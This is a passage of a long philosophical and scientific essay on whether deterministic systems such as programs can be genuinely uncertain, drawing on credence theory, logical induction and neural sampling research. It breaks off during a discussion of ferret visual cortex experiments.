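# Can a Deterministic System Be Genuinely Uncertain?

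## Uncertainty, randomness and determinism: the terms of the question

To be uncertain about something is to lack the information that would settle it and to leave more than one possibility open. People are uncertain about tomorrow's weather, or about whether a shape in the fog is a person. Scientists also speak of uncertainty in animals, brain circuits and computer programs. When an experimenter repeatedly shows an animal the same image, a neuron in its cortex, the outer layer of the brain, responds differently each time. A computer program, by contrast, gives the same output every time it starts from the same internal state and receives the same input. Some theories in neuroscience hold that the brain represents probability through its variability. If they are right, a system whose responses never vary in this way may seem unable to be uncertain.

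In the Nautilus interview *Why the Brain Is So Noisy* (2019), the neuroscientist Matthias Kaschube contrasted brains with computers. He named two likely causes of the brain's variability. One is that a signal reaching a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gets across with a probability of about one half or less. The other is that activity elsewhere in the brain changes how the visual cortex responds at any given moment. Kaschube thought some of this noise might be useful, but he did not claim that only a noisy system can be uncertain.

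*Cellular Mechanisms Contributing to Response Variability of Cortical Neurons In Vivo* (Azouz and Gray, 1999) describes neurons in living animals as highly variable in their responses to a repeated stimulus. Churchland et al. (2010), who analysed recordings from seven cortical areas in monkeys and cats, start from the common finding that the variance of a neuron's spike count (the number of electrical pulses it fires) roughly equals its mean. A neuron that fires ten spikes on average then has a standard deviation of about three, so seven spikes on one trial and thirteen on the next would not be unusual. However, Gur, Beylin and Snodderly (1997) found neurons in the visual cortex of alert monkeys to be highly reliable, contrary to the general view at the time.

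### Determinism depends on the description

Internal variability means the differences these experiments record in a system's internal activity or answers when the same input is repeated, whatever the cause. One possible cause is chance events inside the system. Another is that the system was in a different state the second time, which would change its response even if nothing in it happened by chance.

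Some evidence for this comes from cats. *Dynamics of ongoing activity* (1996) used real-time imaging of the visual cortex and found that the response to a stimulus looked deterministic once the activity already under way when the stimulus arrived was taken into account. Results from one brain area in one species cannot rule out a remaining element of chance, and unreliable synapses suggest that there is one. But the results do show that repeating a stimulus does not mean repeating the state of the brain that receives it. Churchland et al. similarly note that nothing guarantees that the repeated trials in their own data are truly identical.

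The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines the whole world as deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. Applying this definition to a single system also requires a description of what counts as its state and its input. Under a given description, a system is deterministic if its complete internal state and its input allow only one possible output, and stochastic if they allow several, each with a probability.

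A program that rolls a virtual die shows how much hangs on the description. Such a program stores a number, the seed, and derives from it by fixed arithmetic a sequence that looks like a run of dice rolls. The sequence is pseudo-random, which means that a deterministic process produces it although it has the statistics of a random one. Count the seed as part of the program's state, and the program is deterministic: the same seed yields the same rolls in the same order. Leave the seed out, and the same program is stochastic, since it may now return any number from one to six for the same input and the same listed state. (Language models usually pick their words by draws of this kind, so the point carries over to them.)

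This also happens outside computers. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (Nolland, 2025) illustrates it with a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops any whole part. From 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Anyone who knows the exact starting number can work out every later step. But if the starting number is random and an instrument shows only whether each number lies in the left or right half of the interval, the record of lefts and rights has exactly the statistics of fair coin tosses. A finer instrument that divides the interval into 2ⁿ cells lets the observer predict n entries of the record and nothing beyond them.

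The apparent randomness arises because the instrument gives the same reading for many underlying states. Each state has only one successor, but states that share a reading can lead to different readings next. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proves that for a large class of deterministic systems, any instrument with finitely many possible readings produces a stochastic process, however fine the readings are. Conversely, for every stochastic process there is a deterministic system that yields the same predictions.

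Nolland concludes that the contrast between determinism and indeterminism is a feature of our models, not of the world. Even if that conclusion is too strong, whether a brain or program counts as deterministic can depend on how finely we describe it. An engineer can get the finer description of a program in practice by reading out its random seed. Nobody can list the complete state of a brain, so nobody knows whether it is deterministic when described that fully.

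Philosophers also disagree about the probabilities that appear when a deterministic system is described coarsely. On the orthodox view, they express only an observer's ignorance. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) argues that they can be objective chances at the coarser level. In its example, the system's states are real numbers, and its five possible histories never branch. When the values are rounded to whole numbers, the five histories coincide up to the ninth time step and then diverge, so the future is open at the whole-number level even though it is never open at the real-number level. More important for this report, both sides accept that a person can be rationally unsure about something that is already fixed.

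### A varying process, a represented possibility, a statement of doubt

In ordinary speech, "uncertain" can describe a process whose outcome varies, a state that represents several possibilities, or a statement that expresses doubt. These three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

A cheap digital thermometer in a room at a steady 20 degrees might show 19.8, then 20.3, then 20.1. The readings vary, but nothing inside the thermometer represents the range of temperatures the room might have. Somebody who recorded a hundred readings could estimate the thermometer's error from their spread, but the thermometer would still contain no such estimate.

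The next example is a fixed program that computes the chance of rain. It stores the facts that rain falls on 20% of days and that dark morning clouds appear on 60% of wet days and 35% of dry ones. When its camera detects dark clouds, it multiplies 0.2 by 0.6 to get 0.12 (clouds and rain), multiplies 0.8 by 0.35 to get 0.28 (clouds and no rain), and divides 0.12 by their sum, 0.40. The result is 0.30 on every run with the same input. If the result exceeds 0.25, the program closes a skylight. The program has no varying process and expresses no doubt to anyone, yet it contains a number that represents how likely rain is, and it uses that number to control the skylight. The dispute is over whether that is enough for the program to be uncertain.

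A telephone line that plays every caller the same recording of a voice saying "I am not sure" produces a statement of uncertainty without being uncertain, because it has no set of alternatives to be unsure about.

The number in the rain program is an uncertainty estimate, an internal state that represents how likely the alternatives are or how far off an answer may be. The recorded sentence is a confidence report, an outward statement or signal of confidence that may or may not express an uncertainty estimate. In people, too, the report can fail to match the estimate. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) warns that experimental participants may have limited insight into their own uncertainty, and that other processes may intervene between the uncertainty in the brain and the report.

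The same review treats uncertainty about something, such as the tilt of a line, as a property of an observer's beliefs and not of the world. It arises whenever the observer's information fits more than one state of the world, which can happen without any randomness. Walker and colleagues cite the Necker cube, a line drawing that fits two different solid cubes. The drawing is sharp and never changes, but the viewer still cannot tell from it which cube is shown. The doubling rule looked like coin tosses because many states gave the same observation, and here the same relation leaves an observer in doubt.

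Noise is another common source of uncertainty. Specks in a picture of striped lines can make it hard to judge their exact tilt, and so can irregular firing in the viewer's neurons. But noise can cause uncertainty without representing it. A thermometer's jitter gives its owner a reason to be unsure of the temperature, but it does not necessarily record how unsure the owner should be.

A process whose outputs vary can still represent a probability. Suppose a second program, on mornings with dark clouds, answers "rain" three times in ten and "dry" the other seven. The 30% figure appears only in the proportion of answers over many mornings. This is called sampling, which means representing or using a distribution by producing examples from it, with likelier examples produced more often.

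### Credence, posterior and calibration

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability. One is how strongly evidence supports a claim, another is how confident someone is, and the third is a physical feature of things such as radium atoms, which decay at a certain rate whatever anyone thinks. The same mathematics applies to all three, so a number between 0 and 1 could be a probability in any of these senses.

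A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually expressed as a number between 0 and 1. List and Pivato give the example of someone who has watched the first half of an old recorded football match and has a credence of 2/3 that the favoured team will win. The result is already fixed, but the credence is reasonable because the viewer does not know the result. List and Pivato also offer a test. If complete information about the past would push a probability to 0 or 1, the probability was purely a matter of ignorance.

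Determinism in the world therefore leaves plenty of room for credences between 0 and 1. Laplace imagined an intelligence to which nothing would be uncertain, but he supposed that it knew every force and position in nature and could carry out the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no intelligence with that much computing power could exist inside a world remotely like ours, so a world can be deterministic without being predictable from within. The football example does not settle the harder question of whether the one who holds the credence can be deterministic, because in that example only the match's outcome has to be fixed, while the viewer's brain may be noisy.

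A posterior is the probability distribution over the possibilities given the evidence, such as the rain program's 30% for rain and 70% for no rain. In Walker and colleagues' standard example, an observer sees a noisy picture of tilted stripes, and the posterior assigns a probability to each possible angle, perhaps with a peak at 45 degrees. The width of the posterior, given by its standard deviation, serves as a measure of uncertainty. It is still unknown whether brains keep track of the whole distribution or only of a summary like this.

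Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about thirty of every hundred days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a track record, so a single dry day after a 30% forecast is not evidence for or against her calibration.

Metacognition requires more than having a credence. The system must monitor its own cognitive states and use the result, as when a student notices that she only half remembers a date and looks it up before the exam.

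### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers who study prediction classify uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much a system learns, because outcomes can vary even when everything the system can observe stays the same. For example, a player who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next roll. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge and shrinks as it learns, such as a player's uncertainty about whether a die is loaded. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the names to the Latin *alea*, for dice, and the Greek *episteme*, for knowledge.

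Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the system is described, just as determinism does. A coin toss is aleatoric for somebody who knows only that the coin is fair. For somebody who could measure the coin's exact position and spin, much of the same uncertainty would be epistemic, because it would come from not knowing the coin's physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accordingly defines aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness treated as irreducible within a chosen modelling framework. In practice, an extra measurement can reduce it.

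The definition of epistemic uncertainty also needs a qualification, because more data of the same kind does not always reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions and a hidden fair coin that has already landed. In the first region, every observation is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin. In the second, every observation shows how the hidden coin landed. The learner has data only from the first region and must predict an observation in the second. A million more examples from the first region would leave the prediction at even odds, while one example from the second would make it certain. The uncertainty is epistemic because anyone who knew how the hidden coin had landed would have none.

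Young's case is artificial and deliberately extreme. If even a small share of the data comes from the second region, the uncertainty shrinks, though halving that share doubles the number of examples needed. The case shows that "shrinks as it learns" is true only of learning from the right kind of evidence.

### Two questions

One question, then, is whether an uncertainty estimate needs stochasticity or internal variability, which are different requirements. The dice program is deterministic once the description includes its seed, but its answers to a repeated request still vary if its generator continues from where it stopped. The program is therefore a candidate only if variability without real chance is enough. The rain program computes a posterior but has neither stochasticity nor internal variability.

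The other question is what would make an estimate genuine. Obeying the laws of probability cannot be enough, because suitably scaled masses and lengths obey them too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Displaying the right figure is not enough either. Suppose a third program shows 0.30 every morning because somebody typed that number in. Under dark clouds, its display matches the rain program's. On a morning without them, the rain program's figure drops to about 0.13, while the third program still shows 0.30.

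## Arguments that a deterministic system cannot be uncertain

A critic could give four reasons for denying that the rain program is uncertain: it could not have answered otherwise, it is not alive, nothing in its activity varies, and it cannot discover its own unreliability by comparing its answers to the same question, because they are always identical. Each objection is reconstructed below as an argument with explicit premises, which makes it easier to assess. These reconstructions draw on ideas that philosophers and neuroscientists hold, but none of the writers named here asserts any of the arguments in full.

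### The openness argument

1. A system is uncertain about a question only if it could have answered differently.
2. A deterministic system, given its state and its input, could not have answered differently.
3. So a deterministic system is never uncertain.

Taken strictly, "could have answered differently" means that the same system, in the same state and with the same input, might have given another answer. Determinism excludes that by definition, so the second premise is true. But on this reading, the first premise, that an uncertain system could have answered differently, has little support. If a forecaster would give a 30% chance of rain every time she saw the same charts, her consistency would be no reason to say she is sure it will stay dry.

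The phrase can also mean, more loosely, that the system would have answered differently if its evidence had been different. This reading makes the first premise plausible, since it excludes the program whose display somebody fixed at 0.30. But it makes the second premise false, because the rain program's figure falls to about 0.13 when there are no dark clouds, so no single reading makes both premises true.

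Uncertainty requires open alternatives, which may be why the argument is tempting. Here the alternatives are rain and no rain, and both are open because the evidence excludes neither. Whether the system could have said something else is a separate question.

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis distinguishes credence from objective chance and considers how the two combine. People can have credences about chances, and these matter a great deal to his theory. There can also be chances of credences, since what a person ends up believing may be partly a matter of chance, but Lewis asks "but what of it?" and dismisses this case in a sentence.

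A belief can be certain even if the process that produced it was not determined in advance. For example, a coin toss might decide which of two newspapers a man reads, one that would convince him it will rain tomorrow and one that would convince him it will not. Before the toss, the chance that he will come to expect rain is one half, but after reading his paper he has no doubt about tomorrow's weather. The consistent forecaster is the opposite case, since her process is fixed and her belief is uncertain.

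Lewis also gives an example in which arithmetic determines the right credence. Suppose you are 27% confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, 22% confident that the chance is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, which is 62%. Someone who started from the same beliefs and got 62% the first time and 40% the next would have made a mistake.

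A forecaster can be uncertain and still give the same answer every time. A defender of the argument might say that the rain program looks uncertain only because it may answer with a percentage. Forced to choose between "rain" and "dry", it would say "dry" on every cloudy morning, as though it had no doubts. But that is also the best policy for an uncertain forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible. If rain follows dark clouds 30% of the time, always answering "dry" is correct on 70% of those mornings. Answering "rain" at random on 30% of them would make the doubt visible, but would be correct on only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

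### What a credence is

The critic can still object that a number inside a program is not a credence. Whether this is right depends on what credences are, and philosophers disagree about that.

Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, took a degree of belief to be roughly the extent to which its holder is prepared to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how he proposed to measure one. He begins with a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose she prefers A to B but is indifferent between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails". Then she gives heads a probability of one half. With that fixed point, her preferences among further gambles yield a scale of how much she values each outcome. Now let her be indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that yields B if some proposition X is true and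 C if it is false. Her credence in X is

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u stands for the value of an outcome to her. If C is worth 0, A is worth 3 and B is worth 10, her credence in X is 0.3.

A deterministic program can have dispositions of this kind. The rain program's threshold of 0.25 makes sense if closing the skylight loses one unit of fresh air and rain through an open skylight does four units of damage. Suppose an engineer generalises the rule, so that the program closes the skylight whenever the probability of rain times the damage exceeds one. On a cloudy morning, when the program gives rain a probability of 0.30, it will leave the skylight open if the damage would be 3 units (0.30 × 3 = 0.9) and close it if the damage would be 4 (0.30 × 4 = 1.2). An observer who knew the losses and the rule could infer that probability from the point where the program switches, 3⅓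 units, without looking inside the program.

Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. For a bet that pays one dollar if it rains, a probability of 0.30 means a price of 30 cents. The definition assumes that she has only one such price, and determinism, if anything, helps to satisfy that condition. An agent whose price changed without new evidence might buy a bet for 35 cents and later sell it back for 25, losing ten cents whether or not it rained.

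Critics of the betting definition point out that people may refuse to bet, or bet against their real opinion for tactical reasons. Offering the bet can also change the belief it was supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who stakes a large sum on sleeping well tonight and may lie awake because of it. How likely a person thinks something is can therefore differ from how likely she thinks it would be if she bet on it. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* treats this as the fundamental difficulty. These are good reasons not to identify credences with betting prices, but they apply to noisy and deterministic agents alike.

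Lewis and Donald Davidson, in different ways, held that an agent's credences are those assigned by the best interpretation of its behaviour. An interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the agent's choices most reasonable. If the program closes the skylight on cloudy mornings, leaves it open on clear ones and responds to how bad a wet floor would be, then assigning it a probability of rain of 0.30 on cloudy mornings and 0.13 on clear ones makes good sense of its behaviour.

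Interpretation may be too easy a test to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same preferences can fit both probabilistic and non-probabilistic descriptions, and raises the question of why the probabilistic one should be privileged. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, adds that an interpreter can assign credences to an agent whatever goes on inside it. A device with a long list of situations and skylight positions, and no probabilities, might pass. A noisy version could pass too, so any flaw in the test is unrelated to determinism. Davidson himself set a much stricter requirement in *Thought and Talk* (1975), arguing that only a creature able to interpret another's speech can have thoughts. The rain program fails that requirement because it has no language.

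Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reject all these definitions in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). Any account based on preferences has difficulty with an imaginary Zen monk who seems to have degrees of belief about the world but prefers no outcome to any other. A possible reply is that he would still prefer truth to falsehood. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief is a primitive concept, which we cannot reduce to anything simpler and understand through its role in our best theory of rational belief and decision.

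If credence is a primitive concept, there is no definition of it for a deterministic agent to satisfy or fail. Orthodox probability theory still applies, but it does not require a believer's answers to vary. In its standard form, it requires that credences obey the probability laws and that an agent who learns something new adopt the credence she previously held conditional on that evidence. This rule always gives the same result for the same initial credences and evidence, so the theory's ideal reasoner updates deterministically.

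Icard describes more loosely what the various uses of subjective probability share. The probabilities capture how things look to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's values to guide its choices. The rain program does all of this in a rudimentary way. Icard also identifies one important kind of credence with an internal tendency to produce some samples more often than others, but he says he is not claiming that it is the only useful kind.

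On the traditional view, a high credence in rain is a strong attitude towards the proposition that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that it is an ordinary belief that rain is highly probable on the evidence. They say that most epistemologists dismiss views of this type. But if their view is right, being uncertain is a matter of what one believes, so a deterministic system that can have beliefs needs nothing more to be uncertain.

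### Uncertainty about facts that are already settled

The viewer of the recorded football match lacked information about the world, which looking up the score would have supplied. A program can lack an answer even when it needs no further information of this kind. Suppose it contains a correct method for calculating pi but has not yet run it as far as the millionth decimal place. The digit there could not have been different, but the program has no result to use until it does the calculation. If it must act now on a bet that the digit is a 7, a probability of about one tenth seems far more sensible than 0 or 1.

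A system can contain everything that determines an answer without having the answer in a form that guides its behaviour. For example, a chess beginner can know all the rules without knowing whether White can force a win. This answers the possible objection that the program already has the answer because its method and hardware fix what it would print.

Standard probability theory appears to forbid doubt about logical truths. In the version that assigns probabilities to sentences, every logical truth must have probability 1, however hard it is to prove. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, remarked in 1967 that a person who had to bet money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage's example is a person with a noisy brain, so the problem is not specific to deterministic reasoners.

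Ian Hacking responded in the same year with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. Someone may know one fact, know that it implies another, and still not know the second because she has never drawn the inference. As far as she knows, the second could be false, and she may give that possibility some probability.

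Hacking's approach changes what the usual argument from betting shows. A person who sells for ten cents a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7 is certain to lose ninety cents if it is a 7, and the standard theory takes a guaranteed loss as a sign of irrationality. On Hacking's approach, she is irrational only if her knowledge already rules out every way of avoiding the loss. She cannot rule out the other digits, so her price may be reasonable. Hacking's proposal relaxes the standard rules but does not specify which probabilities a reasoner should assign.

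*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities day by day. The algorithm works like a market in which each statement has a share worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The day's price is the statement's probability, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A separate process keeps proving theorems, which gradually settles what the shares are worth.

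The algorithm simulates a growing list of traders. Each trader is a reasonably fast program that computes buy and sell orders from past and present prices, and its orders change smoothly as prices change. The algorithm caps each trader's losses, then merges all their orders into one combined trader, giving less weight to traders later on the list.

The algorithm then searches for prices that leave the combined trader almost nothing to gain. If the trader would buy a share at every price below a dollar, the price goes to a dollar, where buying cannot make a profit. If it would sell at every price above zero, the price goes to zero. Otherwise, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between. Because the orders vary smoothly with the prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the shares at once. On day n the algorithm finds prices at which the combined trader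 can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the unproved statements turn out, so its total gains never exceed a dollar. No single trader with limited losses can therefore make unlimited profits, because the combined trader's profits would then be unlimited too.

Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for successive digits of pi. A trader could sell every share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents per share. That profit would grow without limit, so the price cannot stay at 20 cents. At 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying every share instead. The price has to approach 10 cents, provided that 7s make up a tenth of the digits and no fast program can predict them. Mathematicians believe that 7s occur this often but have not proved it.

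None of these steps uses randomness. Two runs with the same starting conditions produce the same prices, yet the algorithm can be 10% confident about a digit that has only one possible value. It literally satisfies de Finetti's definition, since its probabilities are prices at which it would buy or sell. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and its long-run guarantees do not ensure a good price on any particular day. Even so, its existence alone counts against the openness argument's claim that uncertainty is impossible in a deterministic system.

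### The biological argument

1. Uncertainty depends on noise that arises in living processes, such as unreliable transmission between neurons.
2. A program can only simulate living processes, and to simulate a process is not to have it.
3. So a program cannot be uncertain.

In the Nautilus interview, Kaschube said that an engineer would not normally build unreliable transmission into a system, but that machine learning sometimes uses something analogous to keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely. That exception limits any support his remark gives the argument. He also described a debate about whether the brain's fluctuations carry information or are merely noise that the brain must ignore or average out. If they are merely noise, they are not part of how the brain represents doubt.

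Writers on consciousness offer more developed arguments that organisms differ fundamentally from programs. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He challenges the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. He also separates consciousness from intelligence, and so allows that a machine could solve problems without experiencing anything.

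Engineers can describe a digital computer's software without mentioning the material that runs it. In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that no such separation is possible in a brain, because brain processes at different scales depend on one another and on the material itself. Brains also combine discrete events, such as a neuron firing, with continuously varying quantities. Milinkovic and Aru think these features help explain why living systems support conscious processing and why current AI systems probably do not.

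Both papers are about consciousness, and neither thesis implies that an unconscious system cannot represent how likely rain is. To conclude that such a system cannot be uncertain, the critic must also assume that being uncertain requires consciously feeling unsure. That assumption would exclude much of what scientists already call uncertainty in people. Icard's examples include a visual system that uses the pattern of light on the retina to work out how far away an object is. Researchers who attribute probabilities to such a system think the brain handles them outside conscious control.

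Functionalists have a reply to the claim about simulation. They hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. They can agree with John Searle's 1980 observation that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. But a simulated pocket calculator produces real sums, because producing sums is a matter of getting from the right inputs to the right outputs. If uncertainty is a matter of weighing alternatives in the light of evidence, it is more like the sum than the rainstorm, and its effects can be real, as when the rain program's 0.30 closes a skylight.

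This reply will not persuade biological naturalists who take uncertainty to mean the feeling of doubt, since they deny that functional organisation is enough for feelings. Their view may well rule out this feeling in the rain program, but it would do so whether or not the program was deterministic. A program that drew on physical noise from a component in its computer would still not be alive, and an organism that happened to be deterministic would be, so noise has no role in an argument that depends on life. An argument that depended on noise instead would not exclude machines, since they can have it.

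### The arguments from representation and self-measurement

The remaining arguments make more definite claims about what variability does. The argument from representation runs as follows.

1. To be uncertain, a system must represent probabilities.
2. A system represents probabilities through activity that varies while its input stays the same.
3. A deterministic system has no such activity.
4. So a deterministic system cannot be uncertain.

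Icard's theory comes closest to the second premise, because it holds that many everyday credences consist in how often a person's internal model of the world would produce each possibility. People readily judge that an unseen room is more likely to contain a chair than a stove, and reverse the judgement when told it has a sink. Nobody could store a separate number for every such question. The theory is attractive partly because it answers this old worry about storage, since a model that generates examples does not need the stored numbers.

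However, storage alone does not make variability necessary. The rain program stores three numbers and calculates others when it needs them. In one of Icard's cases, a doctor must decide whether a sore throat comes from a virus or from a bacterial infection that penicillin would treat. She consults statistics on similar patients, perhaps orders a test, and works out the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the method the rain program uses to update on evidence. Icard places such explicit calculation outside his sampling theory but still regards the results as subjective probabilities.

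The argument from representation needs good evidence that brains use their variability to represent probability. It also needs a reason to think that nothing else could represent it, because the fact that birds fly by flapping does not show that aeroplanes cannot fly. Finally, a defender of the argument would have to explain why the dice program's pseudo-random variation does not count. If it does count, the third premise is false of some deterministic systems.

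The argument from self-measurement concerns how a system could come to know its own reliability.

1. To be uncertain, a system must have an estimate of how unreliable its answers are.
2. It can obtain that estimate only by observing how its answers vary when the question stays the same.
3. A deterministic system in the same state always gives the same answer, so it observes no variation.
4. So a deterministic system cannot be uncertain.

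The first premise is too strong for uncertainty about the weather. A system can give rain a probability of 30% without any estimate of its own reliability, as the rain program does. The argument better supports the narrower conclusion that a deterministic system cannot know how far to trust itself.

Even for that conclusion, the second premise is doubtful. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high gives repeatable readings, and someone who looked only at their spread would conclude that it was excellent. Comparing it with a good thermometer would reveal the error. Similarly, a deterministic program could store its forecasts along with the weather that followed. If it rained on 40 of the 100 mornings to which the program gave a 30% chance of rain, its records would contain evidence that its forecasts were too low, even though it never answered the same question in two ways.

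Such records help less with questions unlike any the system has faced before, and the argument from self-measurement is most likely to succeed there. Its defender would have to show that, on such questions, the system's only source of information about its own ignorance is the variation in its answers. She would also have to show that the answers vary more where they are more likely to be wrong, since a system can make the same mistake every time.

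## Neural variability as a way of representing probability

The argument from representation needs evidence for the sampling hypothesis, the main theory that brains use their variability to represent probability. In *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) credit the idea to Patrik Hoyer and Aapo Hyvärinen, who published it in 2003. In *Statistically optimal perception and learning*, Fiser, Berkes and colleagues (2010) made it part of a general account of perception.

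Suppose a walker on a foggy moor sees a dark shape that could be a person or a post. According to the hypothesis, her brain has an internal model of what the world contains and how it produces images. At any moment, the activity in her visual cortex represents one complete possibility, or sample, such as a person twelve metres away. A moment later it represents another, perhaps a post at nine metres. The model produces likelier possibilities more often, so if the evidence makes a person three times as likely as a post, the activity represents a person about three quarters of the time. When the fog lifts, almost every sample is a person at eleven metres, and the activity varies much less. The spread of the samples over time represents how uncertain she is.

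Other parts of the brain can use the samples without needing the 75% figure. Averaging the sampled distances gives an estimate of how far away the shape is. Averaging how well calling a greeting would turn out in each sample gives a reason to call or keep quiet.

Supporters of the hypothesis disagree about which aspect of neural activity represents a sample. Some say it is the voltage across a neuron's membrane, others say it is the neuron's firing rate, and others say it is whether the neuron fires within a short interval.

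### A network that furnishes rooms

Icard identifies many everyday credences with a tendency to produce some samples more often than others, which he calls a propensity. This is a physical tendency, like a roulette wheel's 1/38 chance of landing on 7. The wheel has that tendency even when nobody is spinning it, and a person could likewise have a credence while drawing no samples.

His first illustration is an upright board full of pins that Francis Galton built. Pebbles fall from the top, bounce from pin to pin and land in slots at the bottom, most of them near the middle. The arrangement of the pins determines how likely each slot is, although no part of the board lists those probabilities.

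Icard's main example is a small network that produces furnished rooms. It has five units, for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and each is either on or off. A room with only a stove and a sink is the state in which only those two units are on. A weighted link joins each pair of units. The weight is positive if the two things tend to occur together, like a stove and a sink, and negative if they tend not to, like a stove and a chair.

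The network, a type known as a Boltzmann machine, changes one unit at a time. It picks a unit at random and adds up the weights of that unit's links to all the units that are currently on. If the total is *net*, the unit comes on (or stays on) with probability

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−net)).

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. After many such steps, the pattern of units that are on is one sample. The randomness could come from physical noise or a pseudo-random generator.

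Holding the window and lamp units on while the other three change gives the probability of a chair in a room with a window and a lamp. Icard's results follow if the chair's links have weights of 1.1 to the lamp, 0.9 to the window, and −1.1 each to the stove and the sink. When the stove and sink are both off, the chair's total is 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0, so it comes on with probability 0.88. If one of them is on, the total is 0.9 and the probability is 0.71. If both are on, the total is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45. In the long run, both are off about 69% of the time and exactly one is on about 23% of the time. Weighting the three probabilities by how often each case occurs gives 0.81, which is Icard's figure.

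With the stove and sink held on instead, the chair's total starts at −2.2, which gives it a 0.10 probability of being on. Sometimes the lamp or the window comes on and raises the total, so over a long run the chair is on 24% of the time. With the same ten weights and no unit held on, the stove is on in 30% of samples, and holding the sink on raises that to 56%.

These ten weights replace a much longer list, since five items allow 32 possible rooms and 80 questions about how likely one item is given some of the others. Icard adapted the example from an earlier one with 40 items, which allow over a trillion rooms but would need only 780 weights in a network like his.

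The network would have to run for a very long time to reveal the figure of 0.81, and Icard does not suppose that people wait that long. He describes a simple rule, which is to draw a few samples and give the most common answer. Asked whether a room with a window and a lamp has a chair, someone following this rule would say yes 81% of the time with one sample and 91% of the time with three.

The rule does less well when the probabilities are close. Icard asks whether a room with a stove also has a sink, and expects three samples to favour the sink with "very high probability". But the network includes a sink in only about 56% of these rooms, so three samples would favour it about 60% of the time. Giving the more likely answer 95% of the time would take roughly 160 samples.

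When some mistakes are worse than others, Icard's rule is to add up each action's results across the samples and choose the action with the best total. Suppose a sampler replaced the rain program, with the same 30% chance of rain on cloudy mornings, the same loss of one unit for closing the skylight and the same four units of damage from rain. It draws ten samples. If three are rainy, leaving the skylight open loses 12 units in total and closing it loses 10, so the sampler closes it. If only two are rainy, leaving it open loses 8, so the sampler leaves it open. The sampler would draw two or fewer rainy samples, and so leave the skylight open, on about 38% of cloudy mornings, whereas the rain program always closes it.

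### Evidence from the visual cortex

The sampling hypothesis predicts that, in the dark, any samples in the visual cortex should come from what the animal expects to see in general. These expectations form its prior, the probability distribution that a reasoner has before taking the current evidence into account. When the eyes supply no evidence, the posterior is the same as the prior. In Brandeis University's *In dark, researchers get a glimpse of how brain sees*, two of the researchers who tested this prediction ask readers to imagine a photograph growing dimmer. As its details fade, the visual system has to rely more on its internal model.

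Samples from the prior ought to resemble the pooled samples that the animal draws while looking at ordinary scenes, because the posteriors of any reasoner whose model fits the world average out to the prior. For example, the rain program assigns rain a probability of 0.30 on the 40% of mornings with dark clouds and about 0.13 on the other 60%. The average is 0.20, which is how often it rains.

Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous Cortical Activity Reveals Hallmarks of an Optimal Internal Model*, tested the prediction on awake ferrets with sixteen electrodes in the visual cortex. In every two-millisecond interval, each electrode either detected firing or did not, so there were 65,536 possible patterns. They compared the frequencies of these patterns in darkness and during a film, using a measure of dissimilarity that is zero when two distributions are identical. An earlier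 report of the project, *Matching spontaneous and evoked activity in V1*, describes recordings from 14 ferrets between 29 and 151 days old. Ferrets open their eyes at about one month, so the youngest had almost no visual experience.

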